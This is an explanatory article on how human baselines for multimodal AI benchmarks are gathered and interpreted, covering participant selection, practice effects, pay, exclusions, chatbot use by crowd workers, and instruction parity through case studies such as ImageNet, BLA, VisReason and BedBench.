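# Human baselines for multimodal AI benchmarks: who is tested, under what conditions, and what the score shows

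## What is a human baseline, and what is it for?

A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people reached on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, built to test AI models. Researchers print it beside the models' scores, often as a row in a table or a line across a chart, to give readers a familiar comparison. Many of these benchmarks are for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. Others add video or sound. Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, counted 146 papers that compared models with people and 305 that did not.

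### From a picture to a score

In an invented example, a photograph shows a kitchen table with a plate in the middle, two cups to the left of it and one to the right. The question is "How many cups stand to the left of the plate?" and the four options are none, one, two and three. The photograph, the question and the correct answer together make one item. The correct answer, "two", is recorded in the answer key, which lists the answers the benchmark counts as right.

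A model receives the photograph and the question and returns text. A program compares that text with the key and awards a point if the answer is correct. If the model gets 124 of the benchmark's 200 items right, its accuracy is 62%. Someone who picked options at random would get about 50 right, so the chance level is 25%. On a yes/no test the chance level would be 50%, and 62% would be a much weaker result.

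A model can do better than random guessing without seeing the image. People who write counting questions tend to favor small numbers, for example, so "two" is a decent guess. *MMGist* (2026) tested five models on the question text alone, sampling eight answers per question. On AI2D, a benchmark of questions about diagrams, the models were right 66.7% of the time. A score of 70% on AI2D may therefore be very weak evidence that a model can read a diagram.

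Now suppose that five people answer the same 200 items and average 93%, which becomes the human baseline. The missing 7% might come from lapses of attention, a fourth cup half hidden behind a jug, someone who took "left" to mean the left of a person seated across the table, or a mistake in the answer key. You can't tell from the average how much each of these contributed, or who the five people were.

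### Four uses of the same number

Researchers put a human score to four different uses, sometimes several in one paper.

The most modest use of a human baseline is to check the items. If careful people cannot agree on the number of cups, the item is faulty and a model's failure on it means nothing. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) included only items that people could solve and that had a clear question, a unique answer, a real dependence on the image and no shortcut through the text. A handful of people is enough for this check, because it only has to show that someone who looks at the picture can arrive at the answer in the key.

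Researchers also use the score to show how much models could still improve. In the invented case the gap is 31 points. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, reported in spring 2026 that the best model read analog clocks correctly about half the time, compared with about 90% for people. *AVI-Bench* (2026), a test of combined hearing and vision, compared six participants with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a subset of its tasks. On one of them the model scored 16.50 and the people 90.55. Even a fairly careless baseline would reveal a gap that wide, because the model would still have been far behind if six other people had scored 80 or 95. A two-point gap could disappear or reverse if different people were tested.

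When the gap between models and people is small, people tend to use the human score in a third way, as a threshold called "human-level" that models either reach or miss. Stanford HAI rescales eleven benchmarks so that the human baseline on each equals 100%, and a model at 105% has done 5% better than the people did. A single line on the chart therefore represents eleven separate baselines. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that claims of human-level performance depend on the benchmark and on the people sampled, who are often whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. They would still keep human references, because the public and policymakers have some intuition about what people can and cannot do, and because comparison with people helps to show when a machine could take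 over a task. They propose anchoring the scale to an estimate for the whole world population.

The most demanding use of a human baseline is to support a claim about ability, such as "models cannot judge where objects are" or "models now reason about images better than people". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that a benchmark, unlike a ruler, measures something abstract and does so indirectly. Social scientists call this issue construct validity, which *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) defines as whether a benchmark measures the concept it purports to measure. A human score helps support such a claim only if both people and models needed the ability to answer the items, and only if the people tested represent the people the claim is about.

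A baseline that works well for checking items can work badly for comparing people with models, because the two purposes need conflicting designs. To find out whether the cup question has a findable answer, a researcher wants attentive people who understand what is being asked and have as much time as they like. The people who wrote the question are suitable. Each of these choices tends to raise the human score, so a reader who takes the gap between 93% and 62% as the difference between human and machine vision is including the effect of those choices in the comparison.

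In *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, thirty adults answered the same 60 items with no fixed time limit. They could zoom in on the images but could not make scratch drawings. The paper describes them as a convenience sample, recruited to test whether the benchmark is interpretable, and says their scores do not estimate ability in the population.

### BLA: three co-authors and a trivial task

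One small check can serve more than one purpose, as an older benchmark shows. *The BLA Benchmark* (Chen, Fernández and Pezzelle, 2023) tested whether the models of that time understood basic sentence constructions: active and passive voice, two verb phrases joined by "and", and relative clauses with "who". Each photograph came with four sentences, two true and two false. For a picture of a woman feeding a man, "the man is fed by the woman" is true and "the woman is fed by the man" is false. A program assembled the sentences from existing annotations of the photographs, so the researchers had good reason to check that the sentences made sense.

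Chen and colleagues drew 50 photographs at random for each construction, making 200 image-sentence pairs per construction. Three co-authors judged every pair as correct or incorrect, and their majority vote counted as the human answer. Guessing would give 50%. The human answer matched the key on 92% of the active and passive sentences, 90% of the coordinated ones and 85% of those with relative clauses. They concluded that verifying such sentences is "a trivial task" for human speakers.

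This is a reasonable check on the items, but 85% is surprisingly low for a trivial task. It means that the majority of three linguistically trained authors disagreed with the answer key on 30 of 200 yes/no judgments. Since they presumably understand relative clauses, the more likely causes are errors in the automatically built sentences and the annotations behind them, in which case part of the human shortfall comes from flaws in the benchmark.

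The same three people's scores also showed how much room models had to improve. The best model, BLIP2, reached 64% on active and passive sentences and 52% on the other two constructions, while the other models stayed near 50%. The small size of the panel matters little here, since almost any group of fluent adults would have scored far above the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues took their broader claim, that these are basic abilities which preschool children typically master, from studies of language development in which children chose between pictures or coloured in drawings rather than taking BLA.

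### ImageNet: one labeler and "human-level"

The best-known human baseline in computer vision comes from the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010, before vision-language models existed. Programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's five guesses. The error rate under this rule is called the top-5 error, and the figure usually quoted for humans is 5.1%.

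That figure comes from one person. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, built a web page that showed a photograph beside a list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example images, and let a person pick five. Untrained people found this extremely hard, most often because they overlooked categories they did not know existed. The researchers therefore relied on two labelers who practised first. One trained on 500 images and then labeled 1,500 test images, averaging about one a minute, though some breeds of dog or bird took several minutes. This labeler had an error rate of 5.1%, while GoogLeNet, the winning model of 2014, had 6.8% on the same images. The other labeler trained on only 100 images, labeled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, in nearly half of those cases because they had not noticed that the right category was an option.

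The human score largely measured how well someone had learned the list of categories. Even the better-prepared labeler made about 24% of their errors because they didn't know a category was available, and another 37% because they had to make fine distinctions between similar animals, in a dataset with more than 120 kinds of dog.

In early 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% and called it the first published instance of surpassing humans on this challenge. The margin was 0.16 percentage points, equivalent to two or three of the 1,500 images the human labeler classified. The paper explains how the human figure was obtained and warns that the result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general, since machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects. Microsoft, where the researchers worked,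 was less reserved in its announcement, which said that their system had for the first time eclipsed people's ability to classify the objects in the challenge. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still states that "a trained human" makes about 5% errors on this task, which is literally accurate because the figure comes from one person.

The year in which machines passed "humans" could be 2013, 2015 or 2017, depending on whose answers one uses. That one person's answers give 2015. The second labeler had an error of 12.0%, which the best entry of 2013 had already beaten with 11.2%. Russakovsky and colleagues also calculated the human error when an image counts as correct if either labeler got it right. On the 204 images that both had labeled, this combined error was 2.4%, and the first winner in the textbook's list to fall below it is the one from 2017. These comparisons are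 rough because the samples of images differ.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent about a year redoing the comparison with five labelers. They first revised the scoring, because many photographs contain several of the 1,000 categories (such as a desk with a laptop and a mouse on it) but the original key accepts only one. Allowing five guesses reduces this problem, but it also lets a model given a photograph of a turtle name all five kinds of turtle on the list. Three of the researchers reviewed 182,597 predictions from 72 models and marked each as right or wrong for its image. About 18% of the original validation images had more than one correct label. Under the new scoring, a single guess counted as correct if it matched any of an image's correct labels.

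The people tested also prepared far more. All five had co-written the paper, because it was hard to persuade anyone else to put in the time. They trained for about two months with immediate feedback, consulted dog experts and wrote a 400-page guide to the categories. During the test, they could look at 100 example images per category. Labeling the 2,000 test images took them a median of 36 hours.

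On the original ImageNet photographs, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and three of them beat the best model of 2020, which scored 95.5%. All five beat the models of early 2015 by 3% to 9%, so under this scoring the first claims of superhuman accuracy were premature. The comparison also varied by subject. All five people beat the best model on inanimate objects, while the ten images that all five got wrong were nine of dogs and one of a monkey. On a new set of similar photographs, the people's scores changed by less than one point, while the models in the main comparison lost between five and eight points.

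Three of the five participants had seen the test images during the relabeling. Memory is unlikely to explain the human scores, because those three stayed away from the data for six months afterwards and the two newcomers, who had never seen the images, both beat the best model. Shankar and colleagues measured what a few highly motivated researchers can do after long study, and they warn against treating their human scores as the best possible. Models have also improved since then. *When does dough become a bagel?*, a later study of the remaining mistakes, reports that the best models score above 97% under this more lenient scoring and that nearly half of the answers counted as mistakes were correct.

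The answer key now looks like the least reliable part of the 2015 comparison. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that about 0.3% of the images in their human test were mislabeled. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had trained annotators relabel the 50,000 validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. They used different images and a stricter standard, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other. But the 0.16-point gap between the person and the program in 2015 is only about half of the lower figure and about 1% of the higher one.

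### Which people, doing what, under which conditions?

Reporting standards have begun to cover details that the phrase "human performance" omits. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, the testing conditions, and how the human test differed from the model's. Some multimodal papers already report much of this information. The 92.3% human score in *WOVEN* (2026), a paper on visual world modeling, comes from three paid annotators outside the author team. They answered 990 items, saw the same frames and four options as the models, and could not change an answer after choosing it.

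The ImageNet figure is the error rate of one person who practised on 500 photographs and then chose five labels per image from a list of 1,000, with examples on the screen. It should not be read as the error rate of human vision in general. To interpret any other baseline, readers likewise need to know who was tested, what they did, and under what conditions.

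## Who should take the test, and what may they already know?

Researchers who need a human score usually test themselves, their students, volunteers or paid online workers, because these people are easy to reach. With more money and effort, they can test members of the public or specialists. Readers who see a row labeled "human" probably picture an ordinary adult, but each of these groups differs from that picture in ways that raise or lower the score.

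### Where the participants come from

Benchmark authors and their colleagues take the test carefully and without pay. They also know what each question is meant to test and may have seen the answers, so their scores tend to be high. If they score low, as they did on BLA's relative clauses, the first explanation to consider is an error in the answer key.

Graduate students from the authors' institution know less about the benchmark than the authors do, but resemble them in most other respects. They are young, good at exams and used to abstract diagrams, so they probably score well above the average adult on puzzles and exam questions. They may do worse than average on questions that call for experience outside a university, such as recognizing a farm tool or reading a knitting pattern.

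People who volunteer for an hour of unpaid visual puzzles probably like them, and people who like such puzzles tend to be good at them. Volunteers who find the test hopeless can stop, and if researchers count only finished questionnaires, they lose the lowest scores. But unpaid volunteers may score lower because they have little reason to concentrate by the eightieth question. VRIQ, a set of IQ-style visual puzzles, also relied on volunteers.

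Online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk pay people to complete short tasks. Their workers vary more in age and education than the people in a university department. But workers paid per task can earn more by hurrying, and careless answers pull the score toward chance. Some workers also ask a chatbot, which pulls the score toward the chatbot's.

Testing members of the public in person comes closest to what "human" suggests, although it still favors people who live nearby and have time to attend. Members of the public will probably score below graduate students on tasks that resemble exams, but not on every task. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about colored grids, people's background did not predict their success.

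Domain experts should do better than anyone else on questions from their own field, but their advantage depends on how closely their specialism matches the questions. If the match is loose, they may have to guess like everyone else.

### Subject, task type and items

Participants may already know a test's subject, its task types, or its specific items. For example, a benchmark might include one question that shows a chest X-ray and asks which lung has collapsed, and another that shows a three-by-three grid of shapes and asks which shape fills the empty cell. A radiologist knows the subject of the X-ray question. Someone who has practiced IQ tests knows the task type of the grid puzzle, for instance that the shapes often rotate from cell to cell or that the third column combines the first two. Someone who saw this particular grid last week, or helped to draw it, knows the item itself.

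If a benchmark is meant to measure expertise, test-takers' subject knowledge should count toward the human score. Researchers can screen for this knowledge by asking about degrees and occupation or by setting a short qualifying test. The qualifying test is better because a questionnaire about degrees will miss people who learned the subject without one, such as keen amateur birdwatchers.

Practice with the task type is easier to overlook, and it can matter a great deal. One of ImageNet's two early labelers practiced more than the other and had less than half the error rate, although other differences between them may have contributed. Researchers can ask participants how often they do similar puzzles. They can also give everyone the same practice questions, which narrows the differences between participants but raises the score above a newcomer's.

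Participants should almost never know the questions in advance, so researchers should exclude anyone who wrote, edited or checked them. If that is impossible, a long delay between that work and the test helps, as in the later ImageNet study. When questions come from public websites or published exams, researchers also need to ask participants whether they have seen the questions before.

Whether someone is a "non-expert" depends on the task. A chemistry professor is a non-expert at mazes, while a teenager who plays chess every evening is an expert on questions about chess positions, whatever their school grades. A paper that reports only that its participants "hold at least a bachelor's degree" describes their education, which may have little to do with the task.

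### VisReason: ten students and their strengths

The human score on VisReason, a benchmark for everyday visual reasoning, comes from people picked for particular skills. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) introduced the benchmark and divides its 1,505 questions into ten categories, including spotting the differences between two pictures, solving Sudoku, judging board-game positions and working out where a photograph was taken. The researchers collected the questions from websites and a repository of Chinese civil service exams.

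The researchers recruited ten graduate students from their own institution to set the human score. The paper calls them volunteers, although each received 1,000 RMB, roughly 140 US dollars. The researchers looked for students with complementary strengths and gave each one the kinds of question they were good at. Like the models, the students saw only the image and the question, and they could not use search engines or AI assistants. They got 71.4% right overall, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 47.5%.

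This score is like that of a quiz team that gives each question to whoever knows most about it. A typical member answering all ten categories alone would presumably have scored lower. That hardly matters for some categories, such as spotting differences, where the students scored 77.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 4.8%. No plausible change of participants would close that gap. But on identifying locations, the students scored 80.0% and the model 76.0%, so the model might well have come out ahead if those questions had gone to students with no particular talent for geography.

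Graduate students in China may have prepared for the exam that the civil service questions come from. If so, they will have worked through many diagram puzzles of the same kind and perhaps some of the same questions. Graduate students from the institution also converted the raw questions into the benchmark's format, and the recruitment description does not rule out that some of them later took the test.

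The paper concludes that people solve VisReason "reliably". That is a generous description of a 71.4% score, and of the 45.6% score on Sudoku, which the researchers gave to people familiar with that sort of task. The human study does show that most of the questions have an answer that a suitable person can find in the picture.

### CogSense-Bench: twenty people who wanted to play

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, relied on the test takers' enthusiasm instead. Their benchmark, CogSense-Bench, has 1,000 multiple-choice test questions adapted from older collections of visual puzzles. Some show a grid with a missing cell, while others show several pictures that share a hidden rule and ask which further picture follows it.

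Twenty unpaid participants aged 18 to 34 answered 100 of these questions in an online form, with the same mix of categories as the full benchmark. They took 45 minutes on average, or 27 seconds per question, and scored 88.4%. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, GPT-5.2, scored 40.3% on the full set.

Li and colleagues report that they recruited participants through online platforms "using a random sampling strategy", and that people joined purely out of interest in AI evaluation and to see how they would do. Even if the invitations were random, the participants selected themselves, and people who seek out a test like this are more likely than others to have done such puzzles before. The upper age limit of 34 also excludes more than half of all adults in many countries. The researchers acknowledge that unpaid recruitment makes the baseline less representative, and they decline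 to present it as an estimate for the population.

The twenty participants scored 97.9% in the mental simulation category, where 111 of the 150 test questions come from ARC-AGI and its successor, ARC-AGI-2. The paper cites an earlier estimate that people average 64.2% on the public evaluation puzzles of the first ARC-AGI. Much of the difference probably comes from the format, because the original puzzles require people to construct the answer, while CogSense-Bench lets them pick it from a list. Some of it may come from who volunteered, but the study cannot separate the two effects.

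The same paper suggests how much practice with a task type can help, though its evidence comes from a model, not people. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 35.5% on the test questions. After ordinary fine-tuning on the benchmark's training set of about 105,000 puzzles of the same kinds, it scored 62.3%. People practice on far fewer puzzles, but a participant who has worked through several IQ-test books may have a smaller advantage of the same sort. A few questions about puzzle habits would have shown how many of the twenty participants had practiced this way.

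Even so, self-selection probably can't account for a 48-point gap between people and the best general-purpose model, though it could easily account for ten points.

### When the right participants are experts

Matching people to questions makes more sense when the claim is about specialists. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether models could help scientists decide which experiments to run. Its test has 405 text-only questions drawn from papers published after March 2025. Each question describes the set-up of a real experiment in physics, chemistry or biology and asks what happened.

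The experts who took the test had not helped write it, so they could not know the questions from having written them. Of these experts, 74.4% held doctorates, and the researchers assigned questions by subfield. The experts got about 20% right, while the fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%.

An expert baseline can thus be very low. The participants knew their subjects, but the results of a new experiment are hard to predict. They did seem to know which results they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they judged impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they judged most predictable. The models' own ratings had little relation to whether their answers were right. For a scientist deciding what to test, this difference between the experts' and the models' ratings is more useful than the comparison of overall accuracy.

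Experts were only loosely matched to some questions. Sehwag and colleagues write that experts assessed questions within their area of active research, but their table of assignments lists zoology among the specialisms for optics and laser physics, and "digital technologies applied to education" among those for polymer chemistry. A zoologist's mistakes about lasers are weak evidence of what laser physicists can predict, so 20% may be too low for true specialists.

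Specialists in a question's narrow subfield would be a closer match, but they are also more likely to have read the paper whose result they are supposed to predict. Researchers who recruit them for questions from recent papers need to ask, for every question, whether they have read the source paper.

Developers of vision-language models still use two older benchmarks whose human scores come from very different groups of people. MathVista, by Lu, Bansal and colleagues, asks mathematical questions, some at college level, about pictures. Its human score of 60.3% comes from Mechanical Turk workers who had at least a high-school diploma and had passed short qualifying questions in arithmetic. MMMU, by Yue, Ni and colleagues, asks college-level questions in 30 subjects. MMMU tested 90 college seniors, three for each subject, and let them consult textbooks. The reported scores range from 76.2% for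 the weakest to 88.6% for the best.

A model that scored 70% on both MathVista and MMMU would have beaten the human baseline on MathVista and fallen below it on MMMU. Some of that difference might come from the questions, but much of it is because MathVista tested online workers, while MMMU tested students of the subject who could use their textbooks.

### The same questions, different people

To find out how much the choice of people matters, researchers have to give different groups the same questions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AwarenessBench* with a text-only test of abilities such as judging one's own confidence, working out what other people believe and planning a series of actions. They recruited twelve high-school students, twelve PhD students and twelve engineers, with average ages of 17, 23 and 28. Each person answered 153 questions, which could take up to five hours.

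The best model scored 66.8, compared with 62.7 for the school students, 65.8 for the PhD students and 66.7 for the engineers. This would have looked like a clear win for the model if only the school students had been tested, and like a tie if only the engineers had been.

The groups' scores were still close together compared with the models' scores, which ranged from 42.3 to 66.8. One reason is that all the participants were either well educated or on their way to being so. Another is that Li and colleagues gave every group 100% on two of the thirteen abilities in the comparison, recognizing one's own writing and recognizing attempts at misuse. They had dropped those parts from the human test after three pilot participants got everything right on them. With only twelve people in each group, the order of the three groups could also be partly luck. The study cannot separate the effects of education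 and age, because the groups differ in both.

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of ages. Their benchmark has 388 questions that need little language or knowledge, such as following a line through a tangle, finding the piece that completes a pattern, or counting stacked blocks. Twenty children in each of four age groups (3, 6, 10 and 12) answered the same 20 questions during a 45-minute class period. Sixteen adults with at least a bachelor's degree answered all 388 and scored 94.1%, compared with 49.7% for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro.

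On the 20 questions the children answered, Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds and about 20 points worse than the six-year-olds. Most of the other models scored well below the three-year-olds. Separate results for each age group let readers compare models with several levels of human performance, and they show that "the human score" on such tasks changes a great deal within a few years of childhood. The three-year-olds can't have found the questions very easy, since they scored below a model that fails half of the full benchmark. This undercuts the paper's summary, which says that even three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly".

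The scale is rough, since a difference of 20 points on 20 questions amounts to four questions. All the children came from one school, and Chen and colleagues warn that children elsewhere might do better or worse. Practice may matter too. The researchers chose the types of task by consulting textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development, so schoolchildren may have seen mazes and spot-the-difference pictures more recently than the adults had. The adults' 94.1% covers the full benchmark, so it cannot be compared directly with the children's results.

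### Pay, exclusions and consent

Pay affects who takes part and how hard they try. The AwarenessBench participants received 70 dollars for up to five hours, provided that their answers passed the quality checks. The VisReason students received twice as much, and the CogSense-Bench participants received nothing. None of these studies varied the pay, so they can't show how it affected the scores. A flat fee rewards people for finishing, while a bonus for correct answers would give them a reason to think longer but also to cheat.

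To catch people who aren't trying, researchers often include attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them will get right. They also look for implausibly fast answers. The CogSense-Bench researchers monitored response times and reported that nobody had rushed. The AwarenessBench researchers removed three school students, one PhD student and one engineer, and recruited replacements.

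One of the AwarenessBench checks compared each person's accuracy with random guessing. If p is the share of questions a person got right, p₀ the share expected from guessing and n the number of questions, the researchers calculated

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

According to the paper, answer sheets went to manual review if z was far from zero in either direction. Someone who clicks at random gets a z near 0, while someone who gets 60 of 100 four-option questions right, where guessing would give 25, gets a z of about 8. Read literally, the rule would flag the most capable participants and let random clickers through, so the reviewers must have exercised some judgment, or the paper describes the rule backwards.

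Any rule that removes low scorers raises the average, whether those people were careless or just bad at the task. Researchers can easily defend removing someone who answered ten questions in ten seconds, but removing someone for scoring close to chance is harder to defend because some attentive people will score that low on a difficult test. Researchers can reduce this problem by setting the rule in advance and reporting the score with and without the excluded people.

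Human baselines are also research on people, so they carry obligations that testing a model does not. The CogSense-Bench and AwarenessBench studies both had approval from an institutional review board, the committee that checks whether research treats its participants properly. Participants gave informed consent and could leave at any time. The high-school students also needed permission from a parent or guardian. For BabyVision, the researchers obtained permission from the school and the parents, and the children themselves agreed to take part. These rules affect the sample because students whose parents refuse and participants who leave may differ from those who stay, so a careful report includes the number of people approached and the number who finished.

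### When participants ask a chatbot

A human score collected online may include answers that came from a model. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how often online participants gave such answers in July and August 2025. They surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy, using Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and recorded what the participants typed, copied and pasted. All the participants had an approval rate above 98% for earlier work on their platform.

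Xu and Malkin suspected participants of using AI if they copied text from the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using it. On the standard five-minute survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that they were not answering independently. Both percentages of suspected AI use are estimates because the researchers could not confirm who had used it, but errors in the method are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

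When participants pass questions to the model being tested, the human score moves toward the model's score, because the model is partly being compared with itself. On the invented test about cups on a table, people average 93% and a model 62%. If 8% of the participants passed every question to that model, the human score would fall to 90.5%. If 83.7% did, it would fall to 67%. With a model that is better than the participants, the human score would rise instead.

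These percentages come from an opinion survey with written answers, and the rates on a visual benchmark could be higher or lower. Image questions offer little protection because current models accept screenshots. Chatbot use would probably also be harder to detect, because a participant who reads "C" off a chatbot's reply has nothing to paste, and pasting was the sign that Xu and Malkin relied on most.

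Some familiar defenses against AI use worked poorly in the study. Checking for people who rush would not have worked, because suspected AI users took longer than the others (a median of about ten minutes against six), though the difference was not statistically significant. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use, but the rate was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

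Asking people not to use AI may help a little. On Prolific, none of the 50 people who were asked came under suspicion, compared with four of the 50 who were not, but this difference is too small to prove that the request worked. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites an experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues in which up to 24% of crowd workers used a language model after being asked not to. It also describes its authors' own study on Prolific, where weak protection against bots led to an alarming number of answers that seemed to come from bots, so choosing the better platform is not enough.

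Other checks for AI use were more useful. One was to ask people at the end whether they had used AI, and promise that the answer would not affect their pay. On Mechanical Turk 38.8% said yes, but on Prolific everyone said no, including the people whose copying and pasting suggested they had used it. Another was an attention check that people and models tend to answer in different words. Asked for the shape of a red ball, 80.4% of the suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most of the others wrote "round" or "circle". Ordinary comprehension questions also helped, even though models answer them easily. On one such question, 67.4% of the suspected AI users answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of the rest, perhaps because they used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

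Such tricks will stop working as models and habits change. Xu and Malkin found no participants who had let an AI agent operate the browser, but these agents were not widely available in mid-2025. Most human baselines use small groups, so researchers can avoid much of the problem by testing people in person, with a supervisor present and phones put away.

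## Can people and models be given the same instructions?

A paper may report that people and models received "the same instructions", which can mean that they were given the same words or the same information about the task. In the invented test about cups on a table, the model's prompt might end with a request to put the letter of the answer in curly brackets. A person who clicks on one of four buttons doesn't need that sentence and may find it puzzling. The researcher might also mention, while handing out the tablets, that "left" means left in the photograph and not the left of someone sitting at the table. Even if the written instructions are identical, the people then have information about the answer key that the model lacks.

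### What the parts of a prompt do

A prompt usually describes the task and gives an answer format, and it may also include a request to reason and some examples. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) introduced BedBench, whose prompts contain all four. Most of its thirteen tasks concern objects made of small cubes, which the participant sees from two opposite sides. One task is to decide whether an object has a column more than three cubes high. The short prompt explains what the two pictures show, states the task, and gives the answer format with a sample reply. A longer version adds four steps: study both pictures, count the cubes in each column, compare the counts with three, and check that the pictures agree.

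Thirty volunteers also took the test, answering one question from each task. They received the models' task instructions without the part about the output format. The description of the human test doesn't specify whether they read the short version or the long one, which includes advice on how to solve each problem.

People and models both need a task description that makes clear what counts as a correct answer. Giving both the same wording doesn't help if it is unclear. Another BedBench task is to judge whether an object's silhouette is symmetric. The answer key counts it as symmetric if at least one of its outlines from directly above, the front or the side has mirror symmetry. The short prompt leaves out these three views. The long prompt includes an instruction to check the outlines in the two pictures provided, which show the object at an angle. A person or model could follow the long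 prompt exactly and still get the question wrong. With the short prompt, three models scored between 56% and 58% on this task, and each scored the same without the pictures. The vague wording may not be the cause, but low scores on this task are poor evidence of how well a person or model can judge symmetry.

The answer format matters more to a model, because a program has to read the reply. BedBench counts an unreadable reply as wrong. In its color-counting task, a model must pair each color in the object with its number of blocks, choosing from twelve permitted names such as orchid and slategray. Removing the format for people shifts some of the work to whoever marks the answers, who must decide, for example, whether "pink" means orchid or magenta. VisReason, by contrast, required its students to follow the same answer-format rules as the models.

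The format of BedBench's color-counting task explains little of the gap between people, who scored 93.3%, and the best model, which scored 7.2%. To test whether the format was too complicated for models, the BedBench researchers asked twelve of them about one color at a time. For colors that were present in the object, the models' average accuracy rose only from 32.5% to 33.2%.

On another task, which asked for the number of blocks, the same twelve models scored 39 points higher on average when the researchers turned the open question into a multiple-choice one. The five options were in order of size, and the correct one was always third. One model scored 100% without seeing any pictures by choosing the third option every time. It would make no sense to compare people who answered the open question with models that answered the multiple-choice one.

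Asking a model for an explicit answer can itself make a test harder. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a text-only study by Hu and Frank that tested grammar in two ways. One was to ask a model which of two sentences was better English and have it reply with 1 or 2. The other was to compare the probabilities the model assigned to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Comparing probabilities often gave better results. Millière and Rathkopf call the need to make an explicit judgment an auxiliary task demand, meaning one that lowers the score but isn't part of the ability being tested. Most people would hardly notice this demand, so the same question can be harder for a model than for a person for reasons unrelated to grammar.

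A request to reason also has different effects on people and models. *Seeing Across Views* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of robot scenes photographed from several viewpoints, tried putting two sentences before each question: "You are a careful, step-by-step reasoner. Think concisely." A person would probably take this as a reminder to pay attention. A model may write out intermediate steps, which it can then use to work out the answer. Many recent models do this without being asked, to an extent that depends on their reasoning-effort setting, so the sentences probably matter less than they once did.

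On BedBench, the long prompt and a reasoning mode together raised the twelve models' average accuracy by about 14 points on two tasks, counting the colors and judging whether an object fits in a box, but lowered it on counting the blocks. Because the prompt and the mode changed at the same time, the effect of the extra wording alone is unknown.

Asking for more reasoning can lower performance on some tasks. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that verbal reasoning can make both people and models worse at certain tasks, such as recognizing a face among others that fit a similar description. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) found that longer written reasoning lowered models' scores on some tests of perception and spatial visualization but helped on tests of reasoning. If researchers made people explain every step to match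 the model, they might lower the human score on tasks that people do at a glance.

Finally, a prompt may contain examples. BedBench's sample reply for the column task is just the word "True" in the required format, with no picture. This shows a model how to write its answer but doesn't help a person. A solved example, with a picture and the correct answer, also shows what the question means.

### What one photograph per breed did

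In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, an early model that matches images with text. They also measured how much solved examples can help people. Five people looked at each of 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs and chose one of 37 breeds or "I don't know", without searching the internet.

People were right 54% of the time with no examples and 76% of the time with one sample photograph of each breed. A second photograph didn't change that average, but the most common answer for each image was right 85% of the time, up from 80%.

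Most of the improvement came from photographs that people had been unsure about. When people named a breed, their accuracy rose only from 69.7% to 78.5%. These figures and the overall scores imply that people chose "I don't know" about 23% of the time without examples and about 4% of the time with one example per breed. The answer format therefore partly explains the low score of 54% without examples. People would presumably have scored somewhat higher if the instructions had told them to guess.

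CLIP scored 93.5% with no examples. Both this test and the first human test were "zero-shot", but CLIP had trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet, which presumably included many labeled pets. Many of the people may never have heard of some of the breeds. Showing people one photograph of each breed made up for part of that difference and reduced CLIP's lead from 40 points to 18.

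Giving people and models the same number of examples does not necessarily give them the same help, because they may use the examples differently. Radford and colleagues used the examples to fit a new classifier on top of CLIP. This classifier no longer used the breed names, and the model's performance fell when it went from no examples to a few. People added the photographs to what they already knew about pets. They could also look back at the photographs while they answered, as Radford and colleagues point out in a footnote, but the model could not. Current vision-language models can usually take example images in the prompt, which is closer to what the people had.

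### Is identical text the fairest choice?

The main argument for giving people and models identical text is that if people score higher, the reason can't be that their instructions explained the task better. Readers can also easily check that the instructions were equivalent, because they only need to see one text. Researchers who write separate instructions for people have many small chances to help them, perhaps without noticing.

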